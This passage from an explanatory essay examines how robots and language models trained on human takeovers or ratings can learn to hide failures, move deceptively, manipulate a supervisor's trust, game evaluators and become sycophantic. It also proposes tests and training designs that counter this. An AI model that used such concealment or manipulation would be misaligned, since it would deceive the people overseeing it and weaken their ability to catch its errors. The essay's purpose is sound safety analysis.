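| Concealing | 10 | 30% | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The concealing robot ranks best of the four on takeovers, with fewer than half as many as the legible robot, but it is by far the worst on uncaught failures, with 14 times as many. The two differ only on the 10 tasks that go wrong. They cause equally few unnecessary takeovers, so someone who reviewed only the successful tasks would find them equally easy to supervise.

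Signal detection theory distinguishes legible motion from concealment. At baseline, the supervisor has a sensitivity of 1.95 and a criterion of +0.13. Legible motion raises her sensitivity to 3.48 and leaves her criterion almost unchanged. Concealment lowers her sensitivity to 1.31 and raises her criterion to +1.18, so she is worse at telling failures from successes and much more reluctant to take over.

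Counting uncaught failures as well as takeovers in the training signal can reverse the ranking. If an uncaught failure counts as much as one takeover, the concealing and legible robots tie at 13. If it counts as much as three, the concealing robot has the worst total, 27, compared with 26 for the baseline, 19 for the more competent robot and 14 for the legible one.

But someone or something has to notice those failures. If only one in ten uncaught failures is ever noticed, each noticed failure would have to count as much as 28 takeovers just to bring the concealing robot level with the baseline. The basic form of RLIF doesn't count uncaught failures at all.

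### Hiding failure

A planner that minimizes the legibility score instead of maximizing it will produce deceptive motion. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan describes experiments with Holladay and Srinivasa that deliberately did this. They tested three strategies for a robot with two possible goals: exaggerating its movement toward the wrong goal, switching back and forth between the two, and keeping both equally likely for as long as possible.

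In an online study, 313 people watched a disc on a screen make part of one of these movements and guessed where it was going. Exaggeration misled them most, followed by ambiguity. Another 120 people judged videos of HERB, the two-armed robot from the earlier legibility studies. Its deceptive reach produced far more wrong guesses than its predictable one.

Some viewers stuck to their first guess even after the arm had turned toward its real target. One thought the robot was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening." If supervisors explain away late turns in the same way, a misleading start could fool them for longer than the geometry of the motion suggests.

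In a third study, 12 people played a game in which they had to work out which bottle the robot was reaching for and take it first. After two predictable practice rounds, the robot misled them once. Their trust in it fell significantly, but five of the 12 thought the misleading motion was unintentional, and three of those five attributed it to how the arm had to move. With so few people, the split is only a rough indication, but it suggests that a supervisor could be fooled without suspecting that the robot's training had favored fooling her.

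Unlike Dragan's planner, a simulated robot in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) misled people without being instructed to. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and a program learned a reward from their choices. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp from that angle.

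The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Before that, evaluators could not tell a real grasp from an apparent one, so both received the same reward, and the apparent one was presumably easier to learn.

This is the clearest example of a robot learning to look successful, but its evaluators compared finished clips and could not take over. A supervisor watching through the same camera would have had no reason to step in, so a takeover penalty would probably have favored the same trick.

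### Costly displays of caution

Training on what people see can also make a robot waste effort on looking good. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed both problems mathematically. They compare the true value of a robot's behavior, G, with the value a person would expect it to have given what she can see, G_obs. She may err in two directions:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

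underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it has a larger average overestimation error and looks better to the person. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimation error than the best policy but a lower true value. In that case, people judge the policy more accurately, but the added accuracy doesn't justify the lost value.

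Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of training can go wrong only by producing a policy that shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that the person always sees the same thing in the same situation, and that training has found the policy that looks best to her. The result applies when that policy is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look best to her.

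In the paper's examples, a program installs software while a person reads its log. The program can suppress error messages, so a failed installation looks no worse than one it never attempted. It can also print long, unwanted messages to prove that an installation succeeded. Which tactic works depends on how the person interprets an absence of messages in the log.

The same thing could happen at the packing bench. Suppose the arm packs fragile items into cartons and the supervisor can't see inside a closed one. An intact item is worth 1 and a broken one −3. Careful packing never breaks anything, while hasty packing breaks half the items but saves time worth 0.05. The arm can also hold the carton open to show her the item, which takes time worth 0.2. One supervisor believes 90 percent of closed cartons contain intact items, and a more trusting one believes 99 percent do.

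| What the arm does | True value | Apparent value to the wary supervisor | Apparent value to the trusting supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs carefully and closes the carton | 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Packs carefully and shows the item | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Packs hastily and closes the carton | −0.95 | 0.65 | 1.01 |

An arm trained on the wary supervisor's judgments would show her every item, which is overjustification. If it were trained on the trusting supervisor's judgments instead, it would break half the items, which is deceptive inflation. Neither supervisor would get an arm that packs carefully and closes the carton. The problem changes from overjustification to deceptive inflation when the supervisor's confidence in closed cartons reaches about 94 percent.

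Wide detours around obstacles can be a form of overjustification, and so can the slow approach of the simulated lander that learned from overcautious stops. But the theorem does not apply directly to takeovers. In Lang and colleagues' model, people compare recordings of finished behavior, so a robot that fails to convince them loses only a good rating, but a live supervisor who isn't convinced grabs the arm. If showing her the item prevents enough unnecessary takeovers, it may be the best behavior for the arm to learn.

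### Shaping what the supervisor believes

A robot can also influence how a supervisor will interpret its later behavior. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives the example of a person and a robot setting a table. They have time for two trips, and on each trip only one of them can carry plates, up to two at a time. Both want more plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. The person doesn't know how much of a burden carrying plates is for the robot.

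A straightforward robot brings two plates on each trip, so the table ends up with four. The person scores 4 and the robot scores 2.4. A robot that expects the person to take its behavior at face value brings one plate and stops. She concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself. The table ends up with three plates, the person's score falls to 2, and the robot's rises to 2.8. Nobody rewarded this robot for misleading her, but it found that doing so was the best way to get plates onto the table with less work.

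Whether the trick works depends on what she already believes. If she is fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot and realizes that it may be trying to influence her, a single plate doesn't convince her, and the robot does best by carrying all four. If she has little idea how hard carrying is for the robot, it can influence her even when she reasons perfectly.

Losey and Sadigh then asked ten people to balance a simulated pendulum together with a robot that could also push it. The robot's objective was to keep the pendulum upright and get the person involved. In half of the trials, it pushed the pendulum off balance at the start. In those trials, people worked significantly harder, and the pendulum spent significantly less time upright. People were also less inclined to think the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright, with an average rating of 3.45 on a seven-point scale instead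 of 5.60. Yet they felt they understood the robot about equally well in both kinds of trial.

The researchers used their model to program the unbalancing themselves. The study therefore shows that people respond to this kind of manipulation, but it doesn't test whether a robot would discover it. The researchers had in mind rehabilitation patients, who may let a robot do too much of the work. A penalty for takeovers would have the opposite effect, because it would reward the robot for persuading a person that her help isn't needed.

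Manipulation can also lower trust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering. In one version, the robot assumes that a person who distrusts it will do the opposite of what it says. Complete distrust is then as useful to the robot as complete trust, because it can get the right result by giving the wrong advice, and only partial trust is a problem.

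When trust was near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, the robot in this simulation deliberately lowered it, because bad advice changed trust twice as much as good advice did. Trust that started at 0.33 ended at about 0.22. When the robot instead assumed that distrustful people would ignore its advice and decide for themselves, and the simulated people did so, trust rose to 0.48 and the manipulation disappeared. An extra reward for gaining trust also removed most of the manipulation, except when the robot had only one site left.

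People who reliably do the opposite of what a robot says must be rare, so this particular behavior is unlikely outside a simulation. But it shows that a robot can manipulate people because its designers chose the wrong model of them, even when its only objective is to do the task well.

A robot penalized for takeovers usually benefits from high trust, because a trusting supervisor watches less, as in trust-aware planning. If the baseline supervisor in the 100-task example watched only three-eighths of the time, she would make 3 needed and 4.5 unnecessary takeovers and miss 7 failures, the same number that go uncaught with the concealing robot. It would be hard to tell from the takeover log alone whether a robot hides its failures or has merely persuaded its supervisor to watch less.

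### Language models trained on human ratings

Most of the evidence about training on human approval comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers that get high predicted ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes it more convincing without making it more correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program the model had written worked, and could run their own tests.

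Approval rose after training in all three versions of the experiment, but correctness hardly changed. Wen and colleagues call approval of a wrong output a false positive, which corresponds to a missed takeover by a supervisor.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
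| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that people wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests.

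When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Later criticism has weakened the result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the training code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482. They estimate that this left too little information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models received none of the story text. Because the model seldom had enough information to find the correct answer, and the reward models had no basis for identifying it, the model could learn almost nothing except persuasion.

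Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on details of the setup. They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

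*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say cutting long texts short is common in practice, and they withheld the story from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents. The critics accept that the programming result may hold up better. The training program also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

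The critics accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in commercial products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it answered with praise. Chandna and colleagues distinguish training on ordinary users' reactions, as in this case, from training on paid raters' judgments. Takeovers are closer to user reactions, since they come from someone who is busy with a task and has little time to check.

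In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. In a marketplace test, all four measured kinds of misleading language became more common. In a test of political neutrality, vague wording rose by about 10 percent, empty rhetoric by about 6 percent, and unsupported claims and true but misleading statements by about 4 percent each. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how a bias in people's preferences can pass through the learned reward into a model's behavior.

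These results show that training on ratings can make a model more convincing without making it more correct, but not that it usually does. In the failed replication, training improved accuracy when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. Similarly, if a robot can do its task and its supervisor can see the result, doing the task may be easier than faking it.

### Robots trained on real takeovers

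No published experiment seems to show that a robot trained on real takeovers has learned to conceal its failures, and some results are evidence against it. When four people supervised robots in simulation, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their method, Q-OIL, needed fewer takeovers than the alternatives and succeeded more often. On a real robot arm, it required almost 30 percent less human effort and again had a higher success rate. If that robot had been hiding failures, takeovers would have fallen but the success rate would not have risen.

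But Q-OIL is a poor test of the danger, because it gives the robot a bonus for takeovers instead of a penalty. RLIF does penalize takeovers, but when real people supervised it in simulation, it failed to learn the tasks in the time available, so the robot probably did not learn to hide anything either.

Most simulated supervisors can't be used to test whether takeover penalties lead to concealment, because they are impossible to fool. The program that stopped the lunar lander reacted to the lander's actual descent speed. The model of stalled progress in Q-OIL uses an estimate of how well the task is really going, not how well it appears to be going. A robot trained against either of them would gain nothing by looking better than it is. To test for concealment, researchers would need a simulated supervisor with a limited view and mistaken beliefs, or long experiments with real people.

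One reason to expect the risk to stay small is that real takeovers optimize a robot's behavior only weakly. Teegavarapu and colleagues built their model from 24 sessions of about 8,000 time steps each, which gives a robot little opportunity to discover a subtle way of misleading someone.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that this kind of failure can take a long time to appear, even in a language model. A model learned to reason with an automated evaluator's verdicts as its reward, and its accuracy improved and then leveled off. After much more training, the model learned to get wrong answers approved, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising.

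This protection disappears if a learned model stands in for the supervisor. In OpenAI's experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from less than an hour of human judgments, because the reward model trained on them could score about 70 hours of practice. If a company trained a model to predict takeovers and then trained its robots against that model overnight, the optimization would be much stronger, and the robots could learn to exploit any blind spot the model had copied from real supervisors.

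Fixed observer models also limit the risk. A legible planner with a hand-written formula does not learn from whether people step in, so it can't discover what fools them. Even a planner designed to influence people depends on an accurate model of them. When Losey and Sadigh simulated people who did not learn from the robot's behavior as its model predicted, the manipulative robot sometimes did worse than the straightforward ones. A fixed model can still lead a robot to manipulate people, as the reconnaissance robot's did. But designers can examine a fixed model before they use it, which is harder with habits that a neural network has learned from thousands of takeovers.

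Physical evidence is probably the best protection. A dropped box lies on the floor where anyone can see it, and an arm that pretended to reach for the red box ends up holding the blue one. Lang and colleagues point out that what a person sees could not mislead her if she knew exactly how the robot behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, because she would already know how often it fails. They consider this unrealistic, but a supervisor who keeps finding broken items will get some idea of how often the robot fails.

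A small amount of hard evidence may help a lot in training too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 percent of the questions prevented the collapse. It is unknown whether so little would be enough for a robot.

Physical evidence of a failure is least useful for protecting people when it arrives late. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes real robots that learn without a reward function, from a person who accompanies them and takes over when necessary. A failure that the person doesn't notice at the time can't affect what such a robot learns. If the packing arm learned this way, a cracked item in a closed carton might be discovered only when a customer complained a week later, and by then the arm would have packed thousands more items.

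## Learning from takeovers without rewarding appearance

A supervisor reacts to what she sees and what she expects, so her takeovers are an unreliable record of what the packing arm did. A learning algorithm can allow for this by modeling her expectations, or by checking what would have happened if she had not stepped in.

### Separating what she wanted from what she expected

MILE's takeover formula compares the supervisor's own action with the one she expects from the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık turn it into a learning algorithm by training two neural networks. The policy estimates what she would do, and the robot eventually runs it. The mental model estimates what she thinks the robot will do. Training minimizes

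J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂

J₁ is high when the formula gives a low probability to a takeover that happened, or a high probability to one that didn't. The formula uses both the policy and the mental model, so J₁ adjusts both. J₂ is high when the policy gives a low probability to the actions the supervisor took while in control, and it adjusts only the policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık weight J₁ and J₂ equally (λ = 0.5) and discard the mental model after training.

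Suppose the supervisor grabs an arm that is already reaching for the red box and steers it there. J₂ pushes the policy toward red, where the arm was already going. The easiest remaining way to reduce J₁ is to change the mental model to one in which she thought the arm might go for blue. The algorithm can then attribute the takeover to a wrong expectation, whereas RLIF would have penalized the reach. An emergency stop provides no steering for J₂ to use, so the algorithm could also conclude that she didn't want the red box.

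Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the algorithm on a real arm that had learned from 120 demonstrations but could not fit an octagonal block through its hole. After four rounds of three attempts each, all supervised by a person, the arm succeeded 80 percent of the time, while competing methods that mainly copy corrections improved little. In the ten-person study, the algorithm retrained the arm on each participant's own takeovers, and most participants rated its effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

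These results show that MILE can learn from few takeovers, but not that it attributes them to the right causes. In the earlier packing-bench example, a takeover rate of 84 percent fits a supervisor who thinks the arm has a 50 percent chance of being right and values an error at −3. It is an equally good fit for a supervisor who thinks the chance is 80 percent but values an error at −9. The right fix depends on which explanation is true, because the first supervisor needs a more readable arm and the second needs a more reliable one.

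In theory, MILE could learn from the supervisor's corrections whether an error is worth −3 or −9, because it assumes that she sometimes chooses badly herself, and less often when the error is worse. Under its exponential rule, she would steer to the wrong box about once in 55 corrections if an error is worth −3, and about once in 22,000 if it is worth −9. MILE would need a couple of hundred corrections in the same situation to distinguish the two.

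Korkmaz and Bıyık base the initial mental model on the three attempts that each person watches beforehand. This is a sensible first guess, but it doesn't record what the person concluded from those attempts. Asking supervisors after some takeovers which box they thought the arm was going for would give separate evidence of their beliefs.

A mental model may also fit some people better than others. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, adapted MILE to 876 corrections from the Yale experiments. When they tested their version on people whose corrections it had not learned from, it was significantly worse at inferring the correct goal but predicted the timing of corrections about as well as before. Their version replaced MILE's policies with value functions, so this is only indirect evidence about MILE itself.

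Wang and Fitzgerald's own method learns two value functions without modeling expectations. It learns one from how people correct the robot, by comparing the corrected path with the path it replaced, and the other from when they correct it, by assuming that the robot's behavior got steadily worse until the person stepped in. Together, the two functions inferred goals better than the MILE adaptation and worked about equally well on new people.

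Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used either function to train a robot. For a designer who wants to avoid rewarding appearance, the first looks safer as a training signal, because under the second, the last part of a good reach would count as getting worse if the supervisor grabbed the arm by mistake.

### Weighting takeovers by how readable the motion was

An algorithm can also give less weight to takeovers that happened when the robot's motion was hard to read. Wang and colleagues cite *Legibility-aware learning from corrections* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2024) as an example of building legibility into a model of human feedback. To see why this might help, suppose again that the arm at the packing bench chooses the right box in 75 of 100 reaches, and that the supervisor takes over with probability Φ(3 − 4p), where p is the probability she assigns to the box being right.

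| Motion | Share of takeovers that were needed | Share of uninterrupted reaches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 25% | 25% |
| Readable | 61% | 0.1% |

When the arm's motion is unreadable, 25 percent of the reaches the supervisor interrupts are wrong, as are 25 percent of those she lets continue, so whether she takes over gives no information about whether the arm chose correctly. The algorithm should therefore ignore whether she took over, though it can still learn from where she steered the arm. When the motion is readable, both her takeovers and her decisions not to take over are informative.

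A legibility score could set the weight given to each takeover. A takeover would count for nothing if a model observer still assigned the two boxes equal probability when the supervisor stepped in, and would count fully if the goal was obvious. But if the weight multiplies a penalty that the robot learns to avoid, the robot can escape the penalty by moving in a way that leaves its goal unclear. Designers could prevent this by using the weight only to estimate whether an attempt was good, or by adding a separate penalty for unclear motion.

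The algorithm may often not need the timing. In their 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues found that when the algorithm knew only how a correction began, timing helped it infer the intended goal only if they excluded corrections from the last tenth of the path. Once the algorithm knew where the person had let go of the gripper, timing did not help. People usually let go very close to the right hole, so this result might not hold for a more complicated task.

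### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Engineers can also leave the supervisor's beliefs aside and simulate what the robot would have done without her. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the driverless-car company Waymo did this for takeovers by its test drivers, which the industry calls disengagements:

1. Engineers gave a simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings. They then ran the same version of the driving software that had been in the car.
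2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the collision would have been.

The third step matters because other people respond to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps up the car's speed. In a simple replay, the car slows and the vehicle behind drives into it, because that vehicle never had to slow in reality, although a real driver would probably have braked.

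The data covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them in 2019 with a test driver on board. More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. Schwall and colleagues counted 29 simulated contacts and 18 real ones. None was likely to cause severe injuries, though five of the simulated contacts would probably have set off an airbag. If the 29 simulated contacts are less than 0.1 percent of disengagements, test drivers disengaged more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average.

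The other disengagements were not all unnecessary. Only a tiny fraction were related to safety, and a car can make a serious mistake without hitting anything. Waymo also looks for near misses in the replays and keeps the scenarios to test later software.

The results also depend on assumptions about how other people would react. One replay ended in a head-on collision because the engineers assumed that a driver on the wrong side of the road was too impaired or tired to react. The model gave one fixed response to each situation, although real reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive". According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company uses closed-course tests to check some of the simulator's assumptions, such as how the car brakes.

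For the packing arm, engineers could restart the policy in simulation from the moment of the grab and run it 20 times with slightly different friction and box positions. If the red box reached the carton in 19 of the 20 runs, the algorithm would treat the takeover as probably unnecessary and not penalize the reach. Looking confident wouldn't help the arm, because the replay depends only on what the arm does. But an arm trained on replays could learn to exploit errors in the simulator, and replays of takeovers can't reveal failures that nobody interrupted.

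California regulators have also stopped counting every takeover. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that it dropped disengagement reports because they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably.

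The old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, was narrower than the DMV's description suggests. It covered detected failures and takeovers needed for safety, but a driver who takes over as a precaution often can't know whether it was necessary. The new rule may miss more serious events. If a car with no malfunction misjudges a gap in traffic and the test driver prevents a crash, the company could argue that there was no system failure to report.

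### When nobody steps in

Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that a supervisor's choice not to intervene shows that the robot's actions were good enough. Expert Intervention Learning makes the same assumption. But the supervisor may have been looking elsewhere, waiting to see what happened, or fooled into thinking the robot was doing well.

The absence of a takeover is weakest as evidence of success when a robot has learned to hide its failures. In the earlier 100-task example, 2.5 percent of the baseline robot's uninterrupted tasks failed, compared with 7.4 percent of the concealing robot's. Both robots would have failed 10 percent of their tasks without a supervisor, so the absence of a takeover is little evidence of how well the concealing robot did.

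Wang and colleagues advise researchers to be especially wary of treating a lack of interruption as approval when the robot is highly competent. But that advice is based on the figures that may be mislabeled, and uninterrupted reaches were probably wrong more often with the less competent robot.

A safer approach is to leave uninterrupted attempts unlabeled until independent evidence shows how they turned out. At the packing bench, a scanner could check that each carton holds the right item, and a person could open a random 5 percent to look for damage. Each opened carton would count as 20 in the training data. If 100 opened cartons contained no broken items, the breakage rate would probably be below 3 percent. The arm must not be able to tell which cartons people will open, or it could learn to pack only those carefully.

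### Testing a robot that needs fewer takeovers

Suppose a company trains the packing arm on takeovers and reports that supervisors now step in half as often. The company's engineers could insert known faults to find out whether the arm has improved. The Yale experiment, which used planned failures, is a good starting point.

But the arm in that experiment followed scripted paths, so it couldn't show whether a trained policy disguises its mistakes. The engineers should cause the fault and let the policy produce the motion. They could change the order the arm receives so that it reaches for the blue box, weaken its gripper, or blur its camera. The supervisor would still have the correct order, and the boxes would contain dummy goods.

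They should also measure missed and unnecessary takeovers separately. These invented results come from 200 orders, 40 of them with faults:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Good orders interrupted | 21 of 160 | 5 of 160 |
| All takeovers | 53 | 25 |

The company's claim is true, but supervisors now miss half of the faults. In signal detection terms, sensitivity has barely changed (1.96 before and 1.86 after), while the criterion has risen from +0.14 to +0.93. Supervisors are no better at telling good orders from bad ones and are much more reluctant to step in. They may miss even more at work, where faults are rarer and people are less alert.

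To find out why, the engineers could repeat the test with supervisors who have extra information, such as a camera inside the carton and a screen showing which box the arm has chosen. Suppose these supervisors miss 6 faults before training and 7 after. The extra information would then prevent 2 misses before training and 13 after, which suggests that the arm's failures have become harder to see from the bench. If the informed supervisors also missed 20 after training, a more likely explanation would be that supervisors had stopped paying attention. Extra displays can also make people more likely to agree with a machine, so the engineers would need to count both kinds of error again.

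The packing company should repeat these tests after further training, because both the arm and its supervisors change. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that the most important case is a person who comes to trust a robot too much over many routine interactions, which a single session can't reveal. The company could therefore test both newcomers and people who have watched thousands of successful orders. If only the experienced supervisors miss more faults than before, they probably trust the arm too much, but if newcomers also miss more, the arm's behavior has probably changed.

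Newcomers would need some practice first, since people in the Yale experiment missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second. Each retest also needs new kinds of fault, because once engineers have trained the arm on one fault, catching it again shows little about faults they haven't thought of.

### When predictability becomes the target

Pagliarani and colleagues also propose using corrections and interventions to measure how predictable a robot is. Their predictability score is the average log-probability per step that people's expectations give to the robot's motion when they know its goal. To estimate those expectations, the researchers would first fit a distribution to motions that people demonstrate or endorse. They would then adjust it using takeovers:

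adjusted probability ∝ probability from demonstrations × probability of no takeover

Suppose 60 percent of demonstrated reaches for the red box go straight and 40 percent swing out to the red side. If supervisors leave 16 percent of the straight reaches and 79 percent of the outward ones alone, the adjusted probabilities are 23 percent for a straight reach and 77 percent for an outward one.

The swinging reach now counts as more predictable, although most people demonstrated the straight one. Supervisors let it continue because it was legible, meaning they could tell where it was going. Supervisors are also less likely to take over if they trust the robot more or watch it less, and the method counts uninterrupted attempts as positive evidence. Pagliarani and colleagues call the estimates proxies and recommend checking them under new conditions, against questionnaires and against how well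 people anticipate the robot's actions.

The risk grows if the score becomes a training target. In an example where a humanoid robot hands a cup of water to a hospital patient, Pagliarani and colleagues suggest adjusting the robot's rewards to favor predictable motion when it is unsure how people will move. They do not specify that the reward should use the takeover-adjusted score, but a designer might well choose it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

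log(probability from demonstrations) + log(probability of no takeover)

The second term penalizes takeovers. Raising the chance of no takeover from 16 to 79 percent adds 1.6 to the sum, whether the robot's behavior has become clearer or the robot has learned to hide its failures.

The first term gives some protection. Few people would demonstrate a reach for the blue box that starts by swinging toward the red one, so that kind of deception would score badly. But a weak grip on a cup can look like a firm one, so a handover that is about to spill could score as well as a secure one.

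A designer could instead train the robot on demonstrations and measured task success, and keep the takeover-adjusted score for testing. The test participants should be people whose takeovers weren't used in training, and they should also predict the robot's next move. If the score rises but their predictions don't improve, the robot has probably become better at avoiding takeovers without becoming easier to predict.
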